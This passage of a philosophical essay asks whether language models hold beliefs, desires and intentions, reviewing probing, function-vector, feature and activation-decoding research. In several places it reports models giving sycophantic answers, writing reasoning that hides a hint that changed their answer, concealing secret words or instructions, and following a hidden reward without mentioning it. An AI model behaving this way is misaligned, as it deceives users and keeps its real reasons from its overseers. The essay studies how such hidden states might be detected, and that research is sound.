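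*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) discusses a difficulty that the philosopher Colin Klein found with predictions that resist evidence. Suppose someone predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. For this prediction to make her drink, it has to resist evidence. Otherwise, after a long time without water, she could conclude that she doesn't drink when she is thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change. One could build in an exception for contaminated water, but she would need countless others for everything else that could make drinking a bad idea. If she has desires separate from her beliefs, she can come to prefer bottled water and let her beliefs follow the evidence.

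Junker and colleagues think the dispute conflates two theories. One relies on optimistic predictions that resist revision, and is in fact an attempt to do without desires. The other, from 2015, scores possible courses of action by how much uncertainty they would remove and how close they would bring the agent to its preferred outcomes. Standard versions store what the agent has learned about its surroundings in two tables of probabilities, A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, C.

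An agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue updates table A to expect blue, while table C continues to favour red. It can therefore believe that everything around it is blue and still want to see red. Predictive-processing theorists sometimes call the contents of all three tables "beliefs" because they use the word for any probability distribution. That usage doesn't make the preferences beliefs in the ordinary sense, just as storing *x* and *g* in degrees doesn't make the heater's target a reading. Similarly, Nicholas Shea argued in 2013 that perception and action may involve the same computations but differ in direction of fit.

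Yon and colleagues had noted that newer models might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, and Junker and colleagues show how they could. Both groups recognise that these models no longer explain everything with one kind of state. Experiments have to settle which model fits the brain, but the evidence from reaching counts against any model that uses only one kind.

### Can a state be partly a belief?

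An attitude's strength is separate from how clearly it has one mode, belief or desire. A credence of 0.6 is a weak belief, but it isn't partly a desire. The heater example shows how mode could also vary by degrees.

Suppose the heater's target drifts towards its reading, closing a tenth of the gap every hour. If a draught holds the room at 18 degrees, a target of 21 falls to 20.7 after an hour, 20.43 after two and about 19 after ten. People's desires sometimes adjust to their circumstances in a similar way. If the target closed the whole gap at once, it would be a second reading, and the heater would never turn on. The rate can lie anywhere between no drift and complete drift, and there is no particular rate at which the target stops being desire-like.

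The reading could also drift towards the target, in a mechanical version of wishful thinking. If the heater adds a tenth of the gap to each measurement, it stores 18.3 when the room is at 18 and the target is 21. Its output is 1.35, the same as if the reading were accurate and the target had drifted to 20.7. But if the room stays at 18, the heater with the distorted reading keeps an output of 1.35, while the output of the heater with the drifting target falls towards zero. So observing the output over time can reveal which number has drifted when a single output can't.

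A state that is partly belief-like in this sense differs from Millikan's double states. An intention, for example, may be both fully descriptive and fully directive, whereas the drifting target is not completely either.

### Supposing and accepting

Belief also differs from attitudes that resemble it more closely than desire does, such as supposition. Suppose the heater can make forecasts. Someone enters a temperature of 10 degrees, and the heater calculates that it would need an output of 5.5 to start warming a room that cold. It doesn't produce that output, and the thermometer doesn't correct the 10. The heater uses the 10 in its calculation as it would use a reading, but the 10 isn't linked to evidence and action as a reading is. In this respect, the 10 is much like the detective's supposition that the door was locked.

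People can also act on something they don't believe. In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished belief from acceptance in a context, which means taking something for granted in one's practical reasoning there. Suppose an engineer believes that a beam will hold two tonnes. When she designs a school roof, she assumes it will hold only one, because a mistake could kill someone. If a colleague offers her an even bet on whether the beam would hold one and a half tonnes, she will happily bet that it would. Her belief is the same in both situations. For Bratman, belief is shaped by evidence, we can't normally choose it, and it doesn't vary with the context in this way. Acceptance can depend on practical reasons, and we can choose to accept something for one purpose and not for another.

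| Mode | What changes it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Evidence | Reasoning and action wherever it is relevant |
| Basic desire | Needs, habits or training, but not just evidence that it is unfulfilled | Actions that would fulfil it if the system's beliefs are true |
| Supposition | A choice to suppose it | Reasoning, until the thinker drops it |
| Acceptance | Evidence and practical reasons, such as the cost of a mistake | Reasoning and action in a particular context |

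The engineer relies on a figure of one tonne while still believing the true figure is two, so she must be able to hold both figures at once. If she had only one figure and changed it with the context, she would have unstable beliefs, not a belief and an acceptance. Again, the difference depends on which components can vary independently.

Acceptance may also better describe some behaviour that looks like confused belief. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity, for example, used that law in some tasks and rejected it in another. It might have believed different things in different tasks, or it might have believed the true law throughout and relied on the false one only to solve problems. To find out, a researcher could check whether the model still represented the true law, and treated it as true, while calculating with the false one.

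## Evidence of beliefs and goals inside language models

A researcher who wants to find out whether a model still believes the true law of gravity while it calculates with a false one needs to know how the model internally represents a proposition as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that such a representation should meet before we call it belief-like. They prefer looking inside the model to using bets and scoring rules, which work badly with a system that may not care about payoffs. Researchers can read every number the model computes, change any of them, and run the model again without it remembering what they did.

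### Four conditions for belief

Accuracy requires that most of the propositions the model marks as true are true, at least on topics where we would expect it to know the facts. Otherwise its beliefs couldn't help explain why it performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, since a model that had learned from misleading text might reasonably believe many falsehoods. They chose truth because it is much easier to check.

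Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with one another. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same mark to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also mark compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

Uniformity requires a model to mark truth in the same way for every subject. If truth lay in one direction for sentences about cities and the opposite direction for sentences about numbers, a probe trained on the sentences about cities would misclassify every sentence about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for our convenience. A model could represent truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they learned from one subject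 to identify its beliefs about another.

Use requires the model to rely on its marking of a claim as true or false when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, it should recommend the umbrella. If researchers change that mark to false, it might recommend the newspaper instead.

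Meeting one condition is not enough. An accurate probe may have found a property other than truth, because the true sentences on any list of settled facts are also easy to verify online and accepted by most scientists. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, for example, but a model shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, a coherent probe may be tracking what is true in some imaginary world instead of ours. Use is difficult to test because the effects of a belief depend on the believer's goals. A liar and an honest person both need accurate beliefs, but they say different things based on them.

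Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't specify how an internal representation should change in response to new evidence, although this is much of what distinguishes belief from supposition and acceptance.

### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations for sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes correctly classified over 80 per cent of sentences about common facts as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which searched for coherence and needed no labels, also proved fragile.

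Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in work first released in 2023, found more encouraging results in larger models. They used a simple probe that subtracts the average activation vector for false sentences from the average for true ones. This gives a direction, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the more likely the sentence is to be true. These directions often worked for new topics. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used the direction. They asked it whether a statement was true and shifted its activations along the direction, which could make it treat a true statement as false or a false one as true. This is evidence that the model used the direction, but only for labelling statements, and a belief should also affect other behaviour, such as the advice the model gives.

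Even Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated sentences about cities. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the difference by proposing that truth occupies two dimensions. One direction, *t*<sub>G</sub>, separates true from false sentences in general. The other, *t*<sub>P</sub>, does so for affirmative sentences but points the wrong way for negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation vector that depends on truth is then

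τ*t*<sub>G</sub> + τ*p* *t*<sub>P</sub>

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences, where *p* is always 1, can't distinguish the two directions, so it learns roughly their sum. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and have lengths *g* and *h*. The probe then gives true affirmative sentences a score of *g*² + *h*² and true negated ones a score of *g*² − *h*². False sentences get the same scores with the signs reversed. If *g* is 2 and *h* is 1, true sentences score 5 and 3, and the probe classifies both kinds correctly. If *g* and *h* are equal, true and false negated sentences all score 0, so the probe can't separate them. If *g* is 1 and *h* is 2, true sentences score 5 and −3, so the probe misclassifies every negated sentence.

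All three situations occur at different depths of the same model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained separate probes at every layer of four small models and report mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it always got the order wrong. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked other sentences of that kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

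At layer 7, *t*<sub>P</sub> accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and *t*<sub>G</sub> for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, *t*<sub>G</sub> dominated, and probes trained on affirmative sentences also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not its final representation of truth.

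A likely explanation is that the early layers represent only the association between Paris and France, and later layers process "not". A probe on an early layer can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on statements about where cities are without detecting truth.

### One direction or many?

Poulis and colleagues also tested sentences that are harder to evaluate, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" or the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes could detect the truth of these sentences only in later layers, and probes for simple facts worked poorly on them. This counts against a single truth direction for all sentences, but less clearly against belief. A person reading the equation has no belief about whether it is correct until she has done the sum, and a model may not finish its calculation before the last layers. Asking the model to judge whether a sentence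 was correct also changed the direction and could make probes for factual sentences generalise better. Perhaps the model doesn't fully evaluate a sentence unless the task calls for it.

In 2025, Bao and colleagues found that probes worked well on simple logical transformations but less well on questions from more varied tests of knowledge, according to Poulis and colleagues. The same year, Schouten and colleagues found that putting a premise before a sentence could change whether a probe classified the sentence as true. A belief should respond to a premise if the premise is evidence. But merely supposing a premise also changes what follows from it, so a probe that responds to premises may be detecting what is true according to the text rather than what the model believes.

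The same doubt applies to the broadest recent study. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. The sentences covered definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical and unethical behaviour, and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the others. This uniformity is impressive, but readers of Tolkien believe only that Frodo carried the Ring in the story. A probe that treats Frodo's journey like the boiling point of water hasn't distinguished beliefs about a story from beliefs about the world.

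The probes failed on two kinds of lying. To produce the first kind, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at distinguishing these lies from honest answers.

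The model may not have been lying. The opinion of a stranger with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a mathematics problem, so a model that deferred to her might have revised its belief. In that case, a truth probe should not classify the new answer as a falsehood. But the model's internal states must differ in some way when it is sycophantic, because a probe trained on sycophantic examples could detect the difference. The gap also widened with the training that turns a model into an assistant. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original 70-billion-parameter model but 0.62 in the assistant.

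For the other kind of lying, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then gave it true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies, because a user who had asked for dishonesty would expect falsehoods. A probe that detects truth should rank these statements in the wrong order and score near 0, while a probe that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so under this instruction they did not reliably detect truth or compliance with the user's expectations.

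Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked for every kind of truth and lying by training a probe on all of them together. As with negation, a probe trained on one kind of sentence can't separate the general part of its direction from the specific part, so its failure on other kinds doesn't prove that no general direction exists. When they removed the general directions from the activations, they found others that worked well for one kind of truth and hardly at all for the rest, so the same model contains both general and specific directions.

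The greatest difficulty for attributing belief comes from the experiments that changed the model's activations. Pushing the activations along a specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted one representation to meet the conditions of both uniformity and use, but the directions that best met the use condition were not uniform, and the uniform direction showed no sign of use.

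The model may still use the general direction despite this result. A push towards "true" might mark all the possible answers as true, which wouldn't help the model choose between them. A fairer test would change the mark on one proposition at a time and check whether the model's advice, calculations and plans changed accordingly. Until someone finds a general direction that passes such a test, these results are better evidence for many local records of truth than for a single "belief box". Such fragmentation wouldn't rule out beliefs in models, since a person's beliefs may also be fragmented to some extent.

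### Vectors that start a task

Researchers have much less evidence about desires and intentions than about beliefs. They have studied what a model represents as true more often than what it represents as *to be done*. The best-known candidate for a desire or intention comes from how models learn from examples in a prompt. If a prompt contains "rich, poor; young, old; big, small; up", a model will usually continue with "down" without being told to give opposites.

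Eric Todd and colleagues studied how models do this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). They found that a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, carried a compact representation of the task. To extract it, they averaged each head's output over many examples and added the averages. Averaging removes most of what is specific to "rich" or "young" and keeps what the examples share. When they inserted this sum, called a function vector, while a model processed the word "common" on its own, the model produced "rare". Other function vectors made it translate words into Spanish or name a country's capital.

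The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne suggested in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that function vectors have a world-to-mind direction of fit and may play part of the role of intentions. The vector for opposites makes the model produce the opposite of a word such as "common". It doesn't seem to record any fact about that word, and if the model outputs "ordinary", the mistake is in the output.

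But the vector also arises because the prompt contains pairs of opposites, so it resembles the hen's call in Millikan's example, which both describes and directs. If the model misread the pairs as rhymes, the vector would misdescribe the prompt and direct the model to the wrong task.

A function vector also seems too rigid to be a desire. Someone who wants the door locked may look for the key, phone a neighbour or push a chair against the door, depending on what she believes will work. The vector for opposites triggers a single procedure. To show that a vector is a desire for some outcome, researchers would have to find that it leads to different actions when the model has different information about how to achieve that outcome.

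Recent work makes the vectors look even more rigid. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that a concept's function vector from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word has much the same intention in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues found other vectors that represented the concept more consistently, so, as with truth, the states known to drive the model's output were not the ones that stayed the same across contexts.

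Function vectors can be extracted for explicit instructions as well as for tasks that a model infers from examples. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* and improved the method for choosing which attention heads to use. Such vectors could help show how a model turns a user's request into a goal of its own, if it does.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

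In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how the company's model Claude writes rhyming verse. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether Claude chose the rhyme first and wrote the second line to lead up to it, or found a rhyme only when it reached the end.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement for parts of the model to reproduce what those parts computed, with far fewer units active at a time. Many of these units, called features, correspond to something recognisable. Some respond to the text the model has read, while "output features" make particular words more likely. The researchers traced how features affect one another and diagrammed the steps that led to the rhyme. The diagram is informative about Claude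 only to the extent that the replacement works in the same way.

An output feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second, as were features for other possible rhymes, such as "habit". The "rabbit" feature made the model more likely to end the second line with that word, and it also influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model became much less likely to end with "rabbit". The influence on the earlier words is especially important because a feature that affected only the last word might have been a prediction that happened to appear early.

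Williams's paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* assesses function vectors and these output features, and he explains his reasoning in *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He drew largely on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who emphasised that intentions shape further planning as well as leading to action. For example, someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to work out how to get there, and she stops considering plans that would keep her at home.

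| Mark of an intention | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| It directs behaviour | Both kinds of state cause the outputs they represent |
| It can concern the distant future | "Rabbit" is active several words ahead, but nobody has shown anything like a plan for next summer |
| It can be abstract | A vector can represent "give the opposite" without specifying a word |
| It shapes further plans | A feature for words that rhyme with "it" activates "rabbit" and "habit", and "rabbit" shapes the rest of the line |
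| It commits the agent to one option | Several rhymes stay active and compete |

Even the first of these marks is less certain than it looks. In their initial training, models predict text that someone else wrote and don't act on their predictions. The "rabbit" feature might have developed because it helped predict which word a poet had in mind. If so, then on a theory like Millikan's, where a state's function depends on its history, the feature would describe the poet's plan, even if it now causes the model to write "rabbit". Later training often rewards a model for text it writes itself, which could give the feature the function of directing what the model does. Williams adds that such a state may play a descriptive role while the model reads a prompt and a directive one when it starts to write.

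He thinks commitment is the weakest match. Someone may want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but she can't sensibly intend both, because an intention is meant to settle what she will do. Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both affect the line. If the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.7 and "habit" 0.2, the program that picks the word will sometimes choose "habit". In this respect the features are more like competing desires than an intention.

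Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people committed to a plan often keep a Plan B available, and may even carry out the first plan in a way that makes it easy to switch. The comparison is reasonable, but people normally turn to a Plan B only when the first plan fails, whereas the program can choose "habit" simply by drawing it at random.

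Part of the model's commitment may lie in the text it has already written. After "His hunger was like a starving", few rhymes other than "rabbit" make sense, and every later computation takes those words as input. Examining only the activations at the end of the first line would miss this constraint. A model can commit more explicitly by writing out a plan before acting, since the plan stays in the text and rules out alternatives at each step. The relevant state might therefore be the activations together with the text, and the same might be true of a belief that a model adopts during one conversation.

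### Whose wish is it?

Friedman and Duede report few attempts to match internal states to a list of the typical features of desire. One such list, which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever took from the philosopher Tim Schroeder, includes being disposed to do what one believes will bring about *p*, taking pleasure when it seems that *p*, and having one's attention captured by information about *p*. Researchers could test for the disposition to act and the effect on attention by examining a model's internal states, but it is unclear how they would test for pleasure.

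The closest experimental evidence comes from Gilg and colleagues, whose formula for predicting a model's choices between tasks from its activations still worked to some extent when the model played a different character. But a state that helps predict choices need not be a desire. It might represent how harmful or familiar a task is, and the model might then use that information differently for each character.

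Any search for desires in a language model may instead find the model's representations of other people's desires. Suppose a researcher collects sentences about people who want something and people who believe something, and finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups. When the model reads "Maria wants the door to be locked", its activations move towards "wanting". This shows that the model represents Maria's wish, but not that the model wants the door to be locked, or wants anything.

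Representing what a writer or character wants helps a system predict text, because those desires affect what comes next. These representations can also influence what the model writes. If a character named Maria wants the door locked, the model may continue the story by having her look for the key. An intervention that changes "wants" to "doesn't want" may therefore alter the story by changing only the model's representation of Maria's desire, not a desire of the model's own.

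Large interventions can be especially misleading, because forcing an internal state far outside its normal range can make a representation of a topic act like a goal. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when a text or picture concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers at Anthropic fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, and the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. It said that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. A person who behaved like this would seem obsessed, but in ordinary use the feature indicates that the bridge is relevant.

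Models may be able to distinguish their own internal states from text in their input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, describes inserting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model about its internal states. Models sometimes detected the concept and named it correctly, and they had some ability to distinguish earlier internal representations from input text. This suggests that models can represent the two differently, but it doesn't show that they mark some desires as their own.

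### An experiment on modes and holders

To separate a model's attitudes from those it reads about, researchers could vary the content, the mode and the holder independently. Suppose a model controls the lights and locks in a house where Maria lives. The content is either that the door is locked or that the light is on. The mode is believing, wanting or supposing, and the holder is the model or Maria. This gives twelve combinations. For the door, they might look like this:

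| | The model | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is locked | A sensor tells the model that the door is locked | Maria locked the door and left, and a sensor has since told the model that it is open |
| Wants it to be locked | Earlier training rewarded the model for leaving the door locked | Maria hopes to find the door locked, but hasn't asked the model to do anything |
| Supposes it is locked | The model works out how a burglar would get in if the door were locked | Maria works out the same thing |

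None of the situations given to the model uses the words "believe" or "want". Telling the model "You want the door to be locked" would bring back the problem, because that sentence also describes a wish. Training avoids this by giving the model a tendency to lock the door without any text mentioning that tendency. Researchers would need to confirm that the model pursues this outcome, for example by checking that it finds another way to secure the door when the usual command fails.

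They should also include cases in which the model and Maria disagree. If the model's training favours an unlocked door and Maria wants it locked, a direction for "wanting the door locked" should be active for Maria but not for the model. To represent this, the model would need to link each attitude to its holder, perhaps with tags like those that link names to countries.

The next step would be to copy one factor at a time from one run into another, keeping its value within the normal range. Changing only the content, from the door being locked to the light being on, should make a model that was locking doors turn on lights. Changing only the mode, from wanting to believing, should make it stop trying to lock the door and report that the door is locked. Changing only the holder, from Maria to the model, should make the model start locking the door itself and change its answer about what Maria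 wants. If this last change affected only what the model said about Maria, the researchers would have found a description of a wish rather than a wish of the model's own.

New evidence would also help test whether a state is a belief, a desire or a supposition. When the sensor shows that the door has opened, a belief that it is locked should disappear, a desire for it to be locked should lead to action, and a supposition that it is locked should last until the calculation ends.

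The experiment might also show that the distinction between the model and a character is less sharp than the table suggests. The helpful assistant is a character too, so its wishes might have the same internal form as Maria's, with a different tag. The only other difference might be that the assistant's wishes control what the system does. In that case, researchers could use a direction found from descriptions of other people's wishes to help find the assistant's, as long as they could also read the tag.

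### Does behaviour have to come first?

Friedman and Duede doubt that searching inside models can distinguish attitudes as similar as belief and acceptance, like the engineer's two attitudes to the strength of a beam. An acceptance can be accurate, fit with other acceptances and guide what a system does, so it can meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list. Researchers can't use a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones to determine which attitude it has detected. They have to test whether the attitude changes with the practical stakes.

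Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin by studying behaviour in many settings. They suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. As an example, they describe a 2025 study in which Geng and colleagues asked models whether to ban single-use plastics and then let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the question or read about it, their stated views often changed, and so did their choices.

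They support their argument with a case from biology. Some fish produce a weak electric field to sense their surroundings, and they adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists studied this response by applying signals to the whole body. They didn't realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish hunt. They then applied localised signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

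The objection is correct about probes on their own. But behaviour across contexts is also ambiguous, as in the case of the woman with the umbrella. Suppose a model designs a roof on the assumption that a beam holds one tonne, then accepts a bet that it would hold one and a half. The model might have used a different figure for the beam's strength in each case, or it might have used the same figure in both and given more weight to avoiding a collapse than to avoiding a lost bet. Changing the stakes further would produce more behaviour that fits both explanations.

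An intervention can show whether a model uses a lower figure for a beam's strength when designing a roof than when betting on the beam. Suppose researchers have found a state that encodes the beam's strength, and have checked that changing it affects both the bet and the design. They could then copy the state from the betting run into the roof run. If the model had used the same figure in both, the copy would change nothing, and the caution in the design would have to come from elsewhere in the model. If it had adopted a lower figure for the roof, the copied state would make it design for a heavier load. The researchers could also tell the model about a new test in which the beam held three tonnes. A belief about the beam's strength should change in both runs, while the figure accepted for the roof might stay at one tonne.

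This method needs the varied contexts that Friedman and Duede recommend, because it copies a state between contexts such as the bet and the roof. Researchers must also observe behaviour to learn what the copied state does. Behaviour was similarly useful in the fish research, where scientists watched the fish hunt to work out which signals to try, and trying those signals led them to the mechanism.

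The sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues studied would be a good place to apply it. Researchers could take the state that marks the model's original answer as true and copy it into the run where an expert prefers another answer. If the expert had persuaded the model, copying the state should often restore the original answer. If the model was only going along with the expert, its state would already mark the original answer as true, so the copy should make no difference.

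## Turning a model's internal states into a list of attitudes

Copying a state from one run into another tests for a single attitude that a researcher already has in mind. To discover a goal nobody suspected, researchers would need a method that finds attitudes they didn't specify in advance. In January 2025, Chalmers proposed building one and called the project thought logging. A second system would receive the computational facts about a model, such as its weights and activations, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. It would list the model's attitudes as they changed over time.

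His example is a program playing chess, whose log might contain these entries:

| Attitude | Credence | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | | I win this game |
| Judgement | 0.8 | Moving my queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | | I move my queen to f8 |

The program then moves its queen to f8, for the reasons recorded in the log. Without the first column, we would have only three sentences about a chess game, and we couldn't tell whether the program was trying to win or just expecting to.

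Lewis had suggested a format for such entries in his work on radical interpretation. Each entry gives the subject, the attitude (belief or desire), its degree, the time, and a sentence and context that together identify the proposition. The context matters because "I win this game" expresses a different proposition when the opponent says it. Lewis hoped to analyse every other attitude in terms of belief and desire. Chalmers would also allow entries for attitudes such as supposition, and new notation for contents that no human sentence expresses. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the ones that led to it, which Chalmers calls reason logging. In the chess log, the first two entries would have links to the third.

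The case of *kill* and *humans* showed that a log must record whole propositions, not just active concepts. It must also record the mode of each proposition, such as belief or desire.

Researchers can use probes to assign content to a model's internal states, but only for propositions they have chosen in advance and can label as true or false. Chalmers adds that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals, because researchers would need independent information about the system's goals.

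### Lists of active features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels. It encodes an activation vector as a list of features, each of which is a direction in the space of activations, and then approximately rebuilds the vector from that list. Training rewards accurate copies and penalises the use of many features at once.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three directions, *key* (1, 0), *door* (0, 1) and *lock* (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) exactly as either 1.2 × *key* + 1.6 × *door* or 2 × *lock*. The multipliers add up to 2.8 in the first version and 2 in the second, so if the penalty is proportional to their sum, the autoencoder lists only *lock*. In this way, it can have more features than the vector has numbers. Chalmers describes an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only about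 100 were active at a time.

This training doesn't require the features to mean anything to people. Researchers name each feature afterwards, usually by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can help predict when a feature will be active and still describe only something that tends to accompany what the feature does. Some features may not represent anything. Chalmers mentions one that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this feature may reflect how the model is behaving rather than a concept it is using.

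Another feature seems to indicate that a piece of code is unsafe, which is close to a whole proposition. But a network can't have a feature for every proposition, since a thousand names and a thousand places give a million propositions about who lives where. Researchers would have to combine features, perhaps using tags like those that link names to countries. Chalmers also saw no clear evidence in published work that features encode attitudes such as goals. Sparse autoencoders therefore mostly supply parts of contents and give no reliable information about mode.

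### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text already consists of sentences, and phrases such as "I want to check" or "this is probably" indicate attitudes. It therefore seems to supply both the content of an attitude and its mode.

However, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Šekrst and Geld summarise experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the model often gave the same answer. In other experiments, a misleading hint in the prompt changed the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A log based on this reasoning would omit the hint and might list reasons that had no effect on the answer.

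Written reasoning sometimes shows how a model reached its answer. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) reports that models solving arithmetic problems had not found the answer when they first read the problem, and worked out the intermediate results while writing the steps. This is probably because they needed the steps, whereas a model that follows a hint can reach its answer without writing anything. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a model's attitudes when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. Even then it is probably incomplete, and we can't use it to study systems that don't reason in writing.

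### Asking one model about another's activations

Researchers have also trained language models to describe the activations of other models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of the model they wanted to study. They took activation vectors from the original model, added them to the copy's activations at placeholder tokens, and followed those tokens with a question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers. In each example, the copy had to answer a question about the original model's instructions, give a yes-or-no classification of a text, or supply the words just before or after the place the vectors came from.

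They then tested these oracles on information missing from the original model's input. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used internal states. When models were following a secret instruction, the oracle identified it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent.

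A harder test used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracle had to state a fact about a person, such as their favourite food, from the model's activations for a sentence that contained only the person's name. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for openly available models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The low scores may be partly because the openly available models' activations did not encode the facts in a stable form. These models answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but were close to guessing on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

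The oracles often guess wrongly, and according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), their stated confidence gives almost no information about whether they are right. The question can also supply part of the answer. If a researcher asks whether a model wants the door to be locked, the researcher has supplied the word "wants", and a "yes" might only mean that the activations have something to do with locked doors.

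Even a correct answer might not come from the activations, because the decoder is a language model with its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier decoders on questions such as which currency a country uses. Any model given the words "United States" can answer "dollar" without the activations. An ordinary model given only the input text averaged 64 per cent for Llama 3, the same as the best decoder.

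They then taught a decoder facts about invented people and gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. A faithful decoder would not have reported them, but this one did in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values. But a log made with this decoder would have listed facts that only the decoder had learned as the other model's beliefs.

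### Translating into words and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither a question nor a known answer, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation vector into a few short passages of English, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the vector from those passages alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the greater the verbaliser's reward. On a scale where 0 is no better than always giving the average vector and 1 is a perfect copy, the pairs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

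Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's description already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

In another experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number, but Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the description did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" and steered the model in the same way, odd numbers became much more common. The method can therefore find content that affects a model's behaviour but is missing from its answer.

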